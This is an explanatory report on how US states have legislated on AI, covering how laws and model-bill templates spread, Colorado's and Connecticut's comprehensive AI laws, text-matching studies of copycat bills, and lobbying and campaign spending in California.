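### Self-driving cars

Laws on self-driving cars give a longer record of how states respond to a new technology. Nevada passed the first in 2011. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) uses an NCSL database to track the laws that followed through 2023. It records which of six subjects each state's laws covered, including insurance, licensing, testing and data privacy, rather than only whether the state had a law.

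Legislation on self-driving cars spread widely, but its content differed a great deal between states. Eighteen states authorized testing on public roads. New York and North Carolina required a licensed operator for testing, while Georgia exempted people using an automated system from needing a license. Kansas set up an advisory committee. Only five states had rules on the privacy of vehicle data, and the laws in two of them, Michigan and Nevada, didn't specifically mention self-driving cars.

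Mallinson and colleagues also found that Northeastern states were more cautious and Southern states, such as Texas and Florida, were more permissive. Neighboring states may be competing for the industry, but Southern states also tend to regulate business lightly in general, and the study did not test one explanation against the other. Mallinson and colleagues suggest that states are less likely to copy policies that take a lot of time and expertise to carry out, which may be one reason privacy rules spread so little. The same reasoning would apply to comprehensive AI laws.

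### Senator Maroney's multistate group

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan network, began in 2023 and grew to include legislators from more than 40 states. Senator James Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat, led the group, and the Future of Privacy Forum convened it. Members heard from experts, compared drafts and tried to agree on common definitions so that companies wouldn't face different ones in every state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes such networks as one way states have acted together on technology while Congress has been slow to legislate.

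The group's members included sponsors of comprehensive bills in Colorado, Virginia and Texas. Their bills started from a similar design that put duties on developers of "high-risk" AI systems and on deployers, the companies and others that use these systems to make decisions about people.

| Bill | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 | 2024 | Passed the Senate; no House vote |
| Colorado SB 205 | 2024 | Became law; replaced before it took effect |
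| Virginia HB 2094 | 2025 | Passed both chambers; vetoed |
| Connecticut SB 2 | 2025 | Passed the Senate; no House vote |
| Texas HB 149 | 2025 | Became law after legislators removed most duties on companies |

Maroney's first SB 2 passed the Connecticut Senate in April 2024 but stalled in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. That same month, Colorado Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 205, which was similar to the Connecticut bill in structure and terms, and Colorado's legislature passed it within weeks. This is probably the best example of one state's AI bill shaping another's law. The two states are more than 1,500 miles apart and Connecticut never enacted the original bill, so a study limited to neighboring states or to enacted laws would miss it.

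Virginia's HB 2094, sponsored by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, narrowly passed both chambers in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that its rigid rules would discourage investment and burden startups without large legal departments the most.

In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed a broad bill, HB 1709, in December 2024 and replaced it the following March with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law came from the same family of bills but omits the duties that defined them, including the requirement that companies assess their systems for discriminatory effects. It instead forbids developing or using AI with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, which is much harder to prove.

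### Colorado's law before and after 2026

Legislators narrowed SB 205 under pressure from the technology industry before passing it, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but expressed "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it in the 2025 regular session failed. In a special session that August, legislators considered a broader disclosure bill but only moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

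Polis's working group, which included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists, unanimously backed its March 2026 draft. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider concern about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to block state AI laws and the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its own AI Act. The EU agreement came two months after the draft and so can't have prompted it, but it may have made the final votes easier.

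A lawsuit by the AI company xAI added pressure. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the original law that summer. Under either account, companies faced little immediate risk from the law by the time Rodriguez introduced its replacement, SB 189, on May 1. The House approved the bill 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, so the 2024 law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

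The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), from January 1, 2027, developers must give deployers documentation on the system's intended uses, types of training data and known limits. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision.

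Companies no longer have to conduct impact assessments. The attorney general enforces the law but, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be fixed. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start date.

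### Connecticut's SB 5

Maroney's second SB 2 passed the Connecticut Senate in 2025 but failed after Lamont again threatened a veto, this time over concerns that it could hamper innovation. The third attempt, SB 5, passed the Senate 32–4 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Connecticut SB 5 AI Regulation 2026* (2026). Lamont had by then shifted to "qualified support," and signed the bill in late May.

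Connecticut's SB 5 is designed differently from Colorado's 2024 law, though both have been called "comprehensive," SB 5 in Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes it as "a set of separate AI bills linked together." The law has rules for companion chatbots, social media, hiring software and the labeling of AI-generated content. It also protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers and requires employers to tell the state whether mass layoffs are related to AI. Employers who use AI in hiring or firing have to give notice, but they don't have to audit the software or assess its risks.

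Many parts of Connecticut's SB 5 resemble other states' laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* matches the bill's chatbot reminders (every hour for minors, every three hours for adults) to laws in Washington and Georgia, and its test for whether an operator should know that a user is a minor to Oregon's law. The hiring section draws on Colorado's original law, among others, but is narrower. Colorado's law covered systems "capable of altering" a decision, while Connecticut's covers only those that meaningfully alter the outcome. SB 5 also uses terms from California's and New York's frontier-safety laws but omits most of the duties attached to them. This fits the finding that states copy definitions more than other parts of laws.

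### Many bills, few laws

The multistate group made it easier to introduce a comprehensive bill, since a single legislator can file a prepared text in almost any state. To pass, the bill needs the support of committee chairs, majorities in both chambers and the governor, most of whom had no part in the group. This helps explain why 19 of the "high-risk" bills of 2025 never moved past introduction.

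Party alignment doesn't explain the failures well. Kim found that AI bills are significantly more likely to pass when the sponsor belongs to the party that controls the legislature and the governorship. Maroney had that advantage in both 2024 and 2025, and SB 2 still failed. Virginia was the only state where the bill reached a governor of the other party.

Economic competition seems a better explanation. Lamont and Youngkin both worried that their states would lose innovation or investment. A strict law is riskier for a state that acts alone than for one of twenty acting together, so common bills could have reduced that risk. But legislators in the group couldn't promise that their states would act, so each governor still had to decide whether to act before other states. A comprehensive bill also affects hospitals, banks, insurers, landlords and employers, so it has many more potential opponents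 than a chatbot bill.

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so legislators elsewhere could not learn whether it reduced discrimination or what it cost companies, but they could see two years of industry opposition, a reluctant governor and repeated attempts at revision. These lessons make other states less likely to adopt a law, while most diffusion models are designed to detect increases in adoption.

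States can also copy one another in abandoning a policy, and Gilardi notes that researchers can study this as diffusion too. Connecticut and Colorado both moved from risk assessments to notices within weeks of each other in 2026, probably because they faced the same objections from companies and governors rather than because one followed the other. Connecticut's senators had already cut SB 2 down to mostly transparency rules in 2025, months before Polis's working group first met.

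## How common are AI bills copied from interest groups' templates?

Few AI bills repeat large parts of a known template. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University compared 1,804 state and federal AI bills with three prominent templates and found 25 close matches, or about 1.4 percent. The share of bills that borrow from interest groups is probably higher, because the comparison covered only three templates and could not detect short copied clauses. At most four of the 25 appear to have become law, and one of those is probably a Utah law older than the template it matches.

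### Why legislators borrow text

A model bill is a template that a company, interest group or association writes for legislators to introduce. A copycat bill takes much of its text from a model bill or another state's bill. Many state legislators work part-time with little staff, and a template gives them finished legal language on a subject they may not know well.

Some legislators also want their bills to match those of other states. Washington State Representative Clyde Shavers worked on an AI bill with several technology companies, including Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing employees. Shavers said legislators should work together so that companies don't face conflicting rules, according to The Record's 2024 news investigation *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*.

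Legislators who copy a template can copy its mistakes. A Missouri governor once vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error copied from a template by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). ALEC, a membership group for state legislators funded partly by businesses, promotes free markets and limited government. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) describe the case in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, a study of which legislatures copy most.

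### Counting words and matching sequences

Hansen, Jansa and Gray gathered the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between states from 1982 to 2014. They compared each state's version with those of earlier adopters using cosine similarity, a method also used to detect plagiarism. It counts how often each word appears in two texts and compares the counts:

similarity = Σ AᵢBᵢ / ( √ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ² )

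Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in the first and second texts. Suppose two short bills contain only the words "deployer," "notify" and "consumer." The first uses them 4, 2 and 4 times, and the second 2, 4 and 4 times. The top of the fraction is 8 + 8 + 16 = 32, and each square root is 6, so the similarity is 32/(6 × 6), or about 0.89. Two texts with the same counts score 1, and two with no words in common score 0.

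Bills on the same subject share vocabulary even if nobody copied anything. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average similarity score between a state's law and its closest predecessor was about 63, so only differences between scores are very informative about copying.

Less professional legislatures copied more. A state 0.1 higher on the 0-to-1 Squire index of legislative professionalism scored about 3.5 points lower on similarity. The predicted gap between New Hampshire's legislature, the least professional, and California's, the most professional, was about 21 points. Staff budgets seemed to be the main reason, but that result did not hold in a second model with weaker statistical assumptions.

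States were also more likely to adopt the six policies for which an interest group had written a template, and the texts of those laws were about nine points more alike. However, groups may write templates for ideas that already have support, which would make the templates look more effective than they are.

Cosine similarity ignores word order, so "The employer must notify the worker" and "the worker must notify the employer" score a perfect 1. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, instead used sequence matching, with an algorithm that biologists developed to compare genes. The algorithm finds the best-matching stretch of words in two texts by adding points for each matching word and subtracting them for each mismatch or gap.

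One example compares an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill that both contain the phrase "compact for a balanced budget." If each match earns 2 points and each mismatch or gap loses 1, that five-word phrase scores 10. A longer passage that includes the lines before it has 13 matching words, two mismatches and one gap, so it scores 23 and the algorithm picks it instead. But most of the extra words are standard drafting language ("is amended by adding"), which appears in bills on every subject. Researchers have to discount such language to avoid mistaking unrelated bills for copies.

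Linder and colleagues applied the method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Bills the NCSL had listed as covering the same policy scored higher, which suggests the method works. Republican legislators' bills were more alike across states than Democratic legislators' bills. Shared templates could explain this, but so could closer agreement on policy.

### Copycat bills on all subjects

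The best-known count of copycat bills comes from a 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom. Reporters collected more than 2,100 templates and compared them with nearly 1 million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. They scored each bill out of 100 based on the longest string of words it shared with a template and the number of shorter strings the two had in common.

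The reporters found at least 10,000 bills that scored 80 or more, about 1 percent of all bills. More than 2,100 of these copycat bills, or about 21 percent, became law. Estimates of the passage rate for all state bills range from under 15 percent to over 30 percent, so it is unclear whether copycat bills pass more or less often than others.

The count depends heavily on the cut-off score of 80. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills scored lower but were probably copied. They also missed templates that groups keep private and bills that took an idea without its wording.

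### Twenty-five matches in 1,804 AI bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, by ACLU and Brown researchers (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), compared AI bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three templates. These were Workday's draft on automated decisions, ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the Online Civil Rights Act, written by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a legal advocacy group.

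They split each text into sentences and compared those with at least 10 words. Two sentences matched if they were at least 80 percent similar, based on how many characters must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. For example, two 100-character sentences that differ in 20 characters are 80 percent similar. A bill counted as a close match if it contained matches for at least 10 of the template's sentences.

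| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah (1 each) |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4 percent, matched a template. The number could be lower because one bill could match two templates. Excluding Congress, at most 20 of 1,564 state bills matched, or 1.3 percent. The 2019 investigation found a similar share, 1 percent, but it used about 700 times as many templates, so the similar percentages don't mean that copying is equally common.

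Fourteen of the 20 state matches came from California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Washington. Several of these states have highly professional legislatures, and Hansen and colleagues found that such legislatures copy less. The results may differ because their study measured the text of enacted laws, while Pham and colleagues counted introduced bills. A legislator in a full-time legislature can still file a template that colleagues later rewrite or ignore.

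A match also doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, yet four of the matching bills date from that year. Some of those bills may have shaped the model, or the bills and the model may have drawn on an earlier privacy bill. Pham and colleagues raise the same problem for Workday's template, because only the company and the legislators it approached know when those legislators first saw it.

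Matches with Workday's template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that critical news coverage may have contributed. Sponsors may also have switched to Colorado's May 2024 law, which gave them an enacted text to work from.

The ACLU advocates on these issues. It endorsed the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost line by line but omits the model's part on data security. An ACLU lawyer also criticized Workday's template in The Record. The matching rule is mechanical, so the ACLU's views are unlikely to have affected the counts for the three templates, but they could have influenced which templates the researchers chose.

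### What the ten-sentence test misses

The test can miss borrowed clauses. Key language in Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024 was nearly identical to a template from Workday, but the bill had fewer than the 10 matching sentences the test requires. Its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him the template.

Other critics of Workday count more states. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, a guide from the Communications Workers of America, a labor union, cites a list of 11 states with "Workday bills." The text comparison found six of these, but not Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Vermont or Virginia, most of which had comprehensive bills related to Maroney's. The longer list may include bills that share Workday's approach but little of its wording, and the people who compiled it had an interest in showing that the company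 had wide influence.

The researchers also trimmed the 245 bills that ran over 5,000 words, keeping only the opening and the passages around AI-related terms. This left an average of 23 percent of each bill's text, so they could have missed copied sections in the text they cut.

The largest gap is in the choice of templates. ALEC alone offers seven on AI, according to *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), but the comparison used only one. The others include two from 2023 on sexual deepfakes. Nearly every state now has a law on sexual deepfakes, but this doesn't show that they copied ALEC, since Virginia passed its first such law in 2019. Draft templates are even harder to study, because ALEC removes them from its website if its members or board don't approve them.

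### What the templates require

The templates differ most on who checks an AI system and what people can do if it harms them. The union guide is a set of criteria with examples, so researchers can't search for copies of it the way they can with a finished bill.

| Template | Main provisions | Independent checks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Companies assess the impact of their own decision tools | None | Public officials enforce the law; individuals can't sue |
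| Lawyers' Committee | Bans discriminatory algorithms; requires evaluations before and after use; protects personal data | Outside auditors | Public officials enforce the law; individuals can sue |
| ALEC | Creates a state advisory office and a voluntary testing program | None required | The state can remove a company from the program |
| CWA | Notice, bias testing and limits on monitoring workers | Audits, plus a union's right to run its own evaluation | Workers can appeal decisions and ask for human review |

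ALEC's template puts almost no duties on companies unless they join the testing program. Participants can get relief from state rules, such as lower fines, for up to 12 months, and this can be extended once by the same length. In return, they must report any harm to consumers. The advisory office looks for rules that hold back AI and for gaps in existing law.

The union also has criteria specific to organized labor, such as a ban on using AI to identify or punish union organizers. CWA tells members that transparency is often a good place for lawmakers to start, which fits the pattern that notice requirements pass more easily than other duties.

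### How "controlling factor" narrows a law

Workday's template applies only to tools that a company developed and marketed, or modified, specifically to be the "controlling factor" in an important decision. The Record found this language, with small changes, in bills in at least six states.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and picks 10 people to interview. The software has effectively rejected 950 people, but the employer can say that the recruiter made the decision and the software only assisted. If that argument succeeds, the employer doesn't have to assess the software or tell applicants about it. The law might also not cover a manager who ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's developer didn't design or market it for hiring.

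Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said the clause creates "a loophole that swallows the entire law." Scherer and other critics argue that without outside audits, no company will admit that software controls its decisions. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those that an informed person makes with AI's help. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but it is hard to prove which kind of decision an employer made. Workday also has a direct interest in how the law treats these decisions, since it sells hiring software and faces a lawsuit alleging that its software discriminates.

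Colorado's 2024 law would clearly have covered the ranking software because its "capable of altering" test is much broader. Connecticut's SB 5 requires a meaningful effect on the outcome, which puts it in between.

A text comparison can miss a small change in wording that greatly affects how many companies a bill regulates. Replacing "controlling" with "substantial" in Workday's clause would bring in many more employers, but the two versions would still be over 90 percent similar and count as a match.

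### Which matching bills became law?

Pham and colleagues don't report whether the bills passed, but other evidence answers most of that question. Only Colorado has enacted a comprehensive bill that kept most of its duties on companies. None of the nine bills that matched Workday's template came from Colorado, so all nine appear to have failed. The seven state bills that matched the Lawyers' Committee's model also appear to have failed, and Congress has not passed any of the five federal ones.

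These failures don't show that copying hurts a bill. If each of the 16 state bills had the same 12 percent chance of passing as AI bills overall in 2025, there would be about a 13 percent chance that all 16 failed. The 16 bills also proposed broad duties on companies, and such bills rarely pass, whoever writes them.

The four ALEC matches may have done better. The Utah match is probably SB 149 of 2024, which passed unanimously and created an Office of AI Policy and a "learning laboratory," the two main features of ALEC's template. Morabito presents the law as the template's case study. Utah's office was already setting its research agenda in the summer of 2024, and ALEC didn't finalize its template until that August, so ALEC probably copied Utah. The outcomes of the Indiana, North Carolina and Texas matches are unclear.

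Another ALEC template says that existing discrimination law applies whatever technology someone uses. Morabito says that SB25B-008, a bill from Colorado's August 2025 special session, mirrors this template, but legislators did not pass it.

Unions have won some AI laws, but not by spreading the same text from state to state. CWA lists a 2024 California law that bars AI from replacing community college faculty, and California's labor federation sponsored the state's 2026 limits on automated firing. A New York bill on workplace monitoring and automated decisions, which CWA had considered a good start, stalled after legislators weakened it in committee.

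### The "right to compute"

Montana passed the first right-to-compute law, the *Right to Compute Act* (SB 212), in 2025. It allows the state to restrict the lawful use of computing only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a standard that courts normally reserve for limits on fundamental rights. In the preamble, legislators object to "far-reaching restrictions" on private computing.

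Montana's governor signed the state's right-to-compute law in the spring, before ALEC adopted its template on August 11, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* describes the law as nearly identical to the template, and the order of events suggests that ALEC drew on Montana's law rather than the reverse. Morabito also says that Montana's law helped inspire the template.

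An interest group was still behind the Montana bill. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* traces it to the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board. A February 2025 template from another think tank, the Cicero Institute (2025), defines "computational resources" in nearly the same words as Montana's law. Both definitions begin "any tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure, whether digital, analog" before they diverge. The shared opening is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show which text came first. A single matching definition would also fall far short of a ten-sentence test.

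Similar bills have had less success elsewhere:

- **New Hampshire.** The House rejected a proposed constitutional amendment in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2026). An ordinary bill, HB 1124, won a 15–0 committee vote and passed the House in March, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, as the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records.
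- **Ohio.** A House committee approved an amended version of HB 392 in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). Legislators had introduced it in July 2025, a month before ALEC adopted its template.
- **Idaho.** A bill failed in committee, according to Gizmodo.

### Chatbot templates in 2026

Technology companies were also trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products, according to McQue's (2026) NPR report, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*.

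Nebraska's LB 525, signed in April 2026, has become a template for the industry. Deo (2026) recommends it to other states in *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, a post on a technology trade association's blog. Under the law, chatbots must tell minors that they are talking to AI, and operators must have a protocol for conversations about self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and model developers aren't liable for violations by other companies that build chatbots on their models.

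As with "controlling factor," much depends on how LB 525 defines the services it covers. Their primary purpose must be to simulate human conversation, and the bill exempts voice assistants on consumer devices, tools for businesses and bots limited to narrow topics. A company whose chatbot is built into a search engine or office program might argue that conversation isn't the product's primary purpose. The voice-assistant exemption fits the pattern McQue describes, but we can't tell from its wording alone who proposed it. Drafts, emails and testimony would be better evidence, especially since most chatbot laws date from after April 2025, when the ACLU and Brown data end.

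## Do lobbying and campaign money change what passes?

Lobbying has changed the content of some state AI bills, but nobody has measured how often it decides whether they pass. Meta spent a record amount on lobbying in California in 2025, and the state still passed strict AI laws in 2026. Campaign money had clearer results in California's November 2026 elections, when almost all the legislative candidates backed by new technology-funded groups won. The winners who are new to the legislature have not yet voted on an AI bill.

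### Why influence is hard to measure

Lobbyists spend most of their time on bills that are already moving, which distorts any simple comparison of lobbied and unlobbied bills. Suppose a legislature has 100 AI bills. Twenty have a committee chair's backing, and half of those will pass. The other 80 will all fail. Lobbyists work on 18 of the 20 and 12 of the 80. Nine of the 30 lobbied bills become law (30 percent), compared with one of the other 70 (1.4 percent). The lobbied bills pass about 20 times as often, even though lobbying had no effect. Opposition can even appear to help a bill, because companies rarely fight one that nobody expects to pass.

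Disclosure rules also differ from state to state. Lobbyists in Colorado report whether a client supports, opposes, wants to amend or is only monitoring a bill. California's reports give less detail. Google's report for one quarter of 2024 listed more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies without showing how much it spent on each, according to LAist. Advertising can be even harder to trace. Opponents of New York's frontier-safety bill bought ads on X, which does not publish data on ad spending, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

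The timing of donations also makes them hard to interpret. On September 13, 2024, Google gave $107,500 to 39 sitting legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislature had finished its session two weeks earlier, so the money came too late to change that session's votes, though some legislators may have expected it when they voted.

Lobbyists can also succeed by getting a bill weakened. Senator Scott Wiener softened California's SB 53 after technology lobbyists complained about early drafts, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The bill still became law, so a tally of which bills passed would count it as a defeat for the lobbyists.

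The best-known large study of lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), covers Congress, not the states. The researchers followed 98 issues, which they chose by asking lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. About 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and the better-funded side was only slightly more likely to win.

Defending existing policy is much easier than changing it, which should also help opponents of AI bills. Only 12 percent of state AI bills passed in 2025, so an opponent of a randomly chosen bill would have got the result they wanted 88 percent of the time without spending anything. To show that lobbying against bills works, researchers would have to find that opponents who lobby succeed more often than that on bills with similar prospects. No published study appears to have done this for AI.

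### Bail companies, insurers and facial recognition

Testimony can show more than spending reports about what each group wanted. Jacobson and colleagues used it to trace how industries approached three early AI bills. In one case, an industry asked for regulation.

Idaho's HB 118 of 2019 dealt with software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Courts can use these scores to release people who would otherwise have to post bail, which threatens the companies that insure bail. Their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, played a central part in drafting and amending the bill, and the group's executive director, Jeff Clayton, testified for the bill.

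Supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the original text would have required proof that it was not. A representative of Idaho's criminal defense lawyers objected that the existing bail system was already unfair to people without money, and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem." The bill narrowly got out of committee. The sponsor, a Republican, then agreed to drop the requirement for proof but keep the requirement to open the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. Both chambers passed that version unanimously.

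The bail industry got a law that made a technology that threatened its business open to scrutiny, but the ACLU also had influence. An ACLU representative told legislators about a lawsuit over an algorithm Idaho had used in Medicaid decisions, which interested some who had opposed the bill. The industry and the ACLU wanted the same rule for different reasons, so it's impossible to tell from the outcome which of them mattered more.

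In Colorado in 2021, insurers fought SB 169, which required them to test their algorithms for discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for major changes and exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. The bill passed on a party-line vote in a legislature controlled by Democrats. The insurers' objections seem to have mattered mostly to Republicans, who didn't have enough votes to stop it.

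A year later, Colorado's SB 113 limited public agencies' use of facial recognition, including by pausing new purchases by police and schools. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company founded in 2017 with little lobbying experience. Six academics supported it. A representative of the state's police chiefs favored a pause until there were rules and guidance, while the director of an information-sharing group for law enforcement said the tools could improve public safety if agencies used them under reasonable rules. Some Republicans voted for the bill, including legislators who had spoken strongly against the insurance bill.

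Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Republicans are more likely to unite against a bill when businesses that use the technology also oppose the bill. Their survey offers some support, since Republican legislators ranked listening to private companies as more important than Democrats did. But of the two Colorado bills, SB 169 put duties on private companies while SB 113 restricted public agencies, and racial discrimination dominated the debate only on SB 169. Any of these differences could explain the extra Republican votes.

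The study covers only bills that became law, and these three passed when few AI developers lobbied state legislatures. Later fights over bills on automated decisions involved many more companies.

### How support for AB 2930 changed

California's AB 2930 of 2024 would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination. *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) reported that Workday endorsed the bill after legislators removed a provision letting individuals sue. Workday is a software company whose template shaped several similar bills. It argued that lawsuits would leave decisions to judges, most of whom aren't technical experts, and could lead to inconsistent rules.

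Removing people's right to sue did not win over business as a whole. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because companies' assessments could become public in litigation. The change also went against unions and consumer groups, which wanted people to be able to sue. Late amendments then narrowed the bill to employment, and its author did not bring it to a final vote.

The bill's history shows why recording a single position for each group can mislead. Workday's support for the amended bill doesn't show that the company would have supported the original, or that it caused the amendment. A study that recorded only final positions would also count the bill's failure as a loss for Workday, which sells hiring software and might have been nearly as content with no law.

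Opposition can also come from groups that want a stricter law. In Colorado, the state's AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, opposed the comprehensive bill of 2024 because it relied on companies to report their own problems. At the same time, the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, was running ads against such bills. A count of opponents would combine these two groups even though they wanted nearly opposite things.

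### What companies report spending

California has some of the most detailed public figures on AI companies' lobbying. The table gives 2025 amounts from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The companies' totals can include lobbying on subjects other than AI.

| Organization | Kind | Spending in California, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Technology company | at least $4.6 million |
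| Google | Technology company | over $3.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital firm with AI and cryptocurrency investments | $300,000 |
| Anthropic | AI developer | over $200,000 |
| OpenAI | AI developer | over $155,000 |
| TechEquity | Nonprofit that favors AI regulation | nearly $200,000 (issue advocacy) |

The five companies together spent about $8.8 million on lobbying, roughly 44 times as much as TechEquity. Organizations of all kinds spent about $540 million on lobbying in the state in 2024, according to CalMatters (2025), so the five companies' share would be less than 2 percent.

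A larger figure in the same analysis, $39 million, combines lobbying on AI with spending by cryptocurrency companies, campaign contributions, and gifts to nonprofits that officials had requested. Meta spent nearly $30 million of this, including more than $25 million given to political committees. The company also gave about $1.2 million to nonprofits at the request of officials, including Governor Gavin Newsom. A spokesperson for Newsom said these payments do not influence the governor's decisions.

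The table omits trade groups and unions because their total spending would be a poor measure of their lobbying on AI. CalChamber and the state's labor federation also lobby on many other subjects, such as wages and taxes. The number of bills gives some idea of the unions' interest. *States Move to Regulate Workplace Tech as Automation, Monitoring Spread Across Sectors* (PYMNTS, 2025) cites a UC Berkeley Labor Center count of more than 350 state bills on workplace technology in 2025. It describes growing coalitions of unions, professional associations and civil-society groups that support limits on workplace technology, and aggressive lobbying by technology firms against them.

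Safety groups are hard to separate from the industry. Anthropic, an AI developer with its own commercial interests, helps fund a campaign network that supports stronger safeguards. Counting Anthropic's lobbying and Meta's together as "industry spending" would combine companies that often disagree about what the law should require.

Lobbying has grown in New York too. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that several large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy there since 2023, and that Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated on measures like the state's frontier-safety bill.

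Lobbying totals in California so far don't closely match which AI bills became law. In 2024 Google spent $10 million in the state, partly to defeat AI regulations, and Newsom vetoed that year's main frontier-safety bill. In 2025 Google spent far less and Meta spent more than ever. Newsom vetoed bills on automated firing and children's chatbots that year, then signed strict laws on both subjects in 2026. Full-year spending figures for 2026 aren't available yet because reports for the last quarter are due in early 2027. Lobbying may have delayed the 2026 laws, weakened them or made no difference, and annual totals for a few companies aren't enough to show which.

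### Technology money in California's 2026 elections

Companies can also try to influence who writes the laws. An individual can give a candidate for California's legislature at most $5,900 per election, but there is no limit on independent expenditures, such as ads a group pays for without coordinating with a campaign. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that this outside spending on legislative races reached $128 million by October 29, 2026, up from $74 million in 2022. Technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of the contributions to the groups that spent this money.

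Two new groups spent the most technology money. Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Both backed moderate Democrats against more progressive ones, and almost all their candidates won, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). At least nine Democrats with business backing will join the legislature.

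The most expensive example is the race for a seat covering parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. Ada Briceño, a labor leader, had the state party's endorsement, and her own polling showed her well ahead of Mark Pulido, a city council member. Before the June primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two local cardrooms spent $500,000 to support Briceño. Pulido advanced and later won the seat. Briceño blames the money, and the reversal fits that explanation, although a campaign's internal polls are often optimistic.

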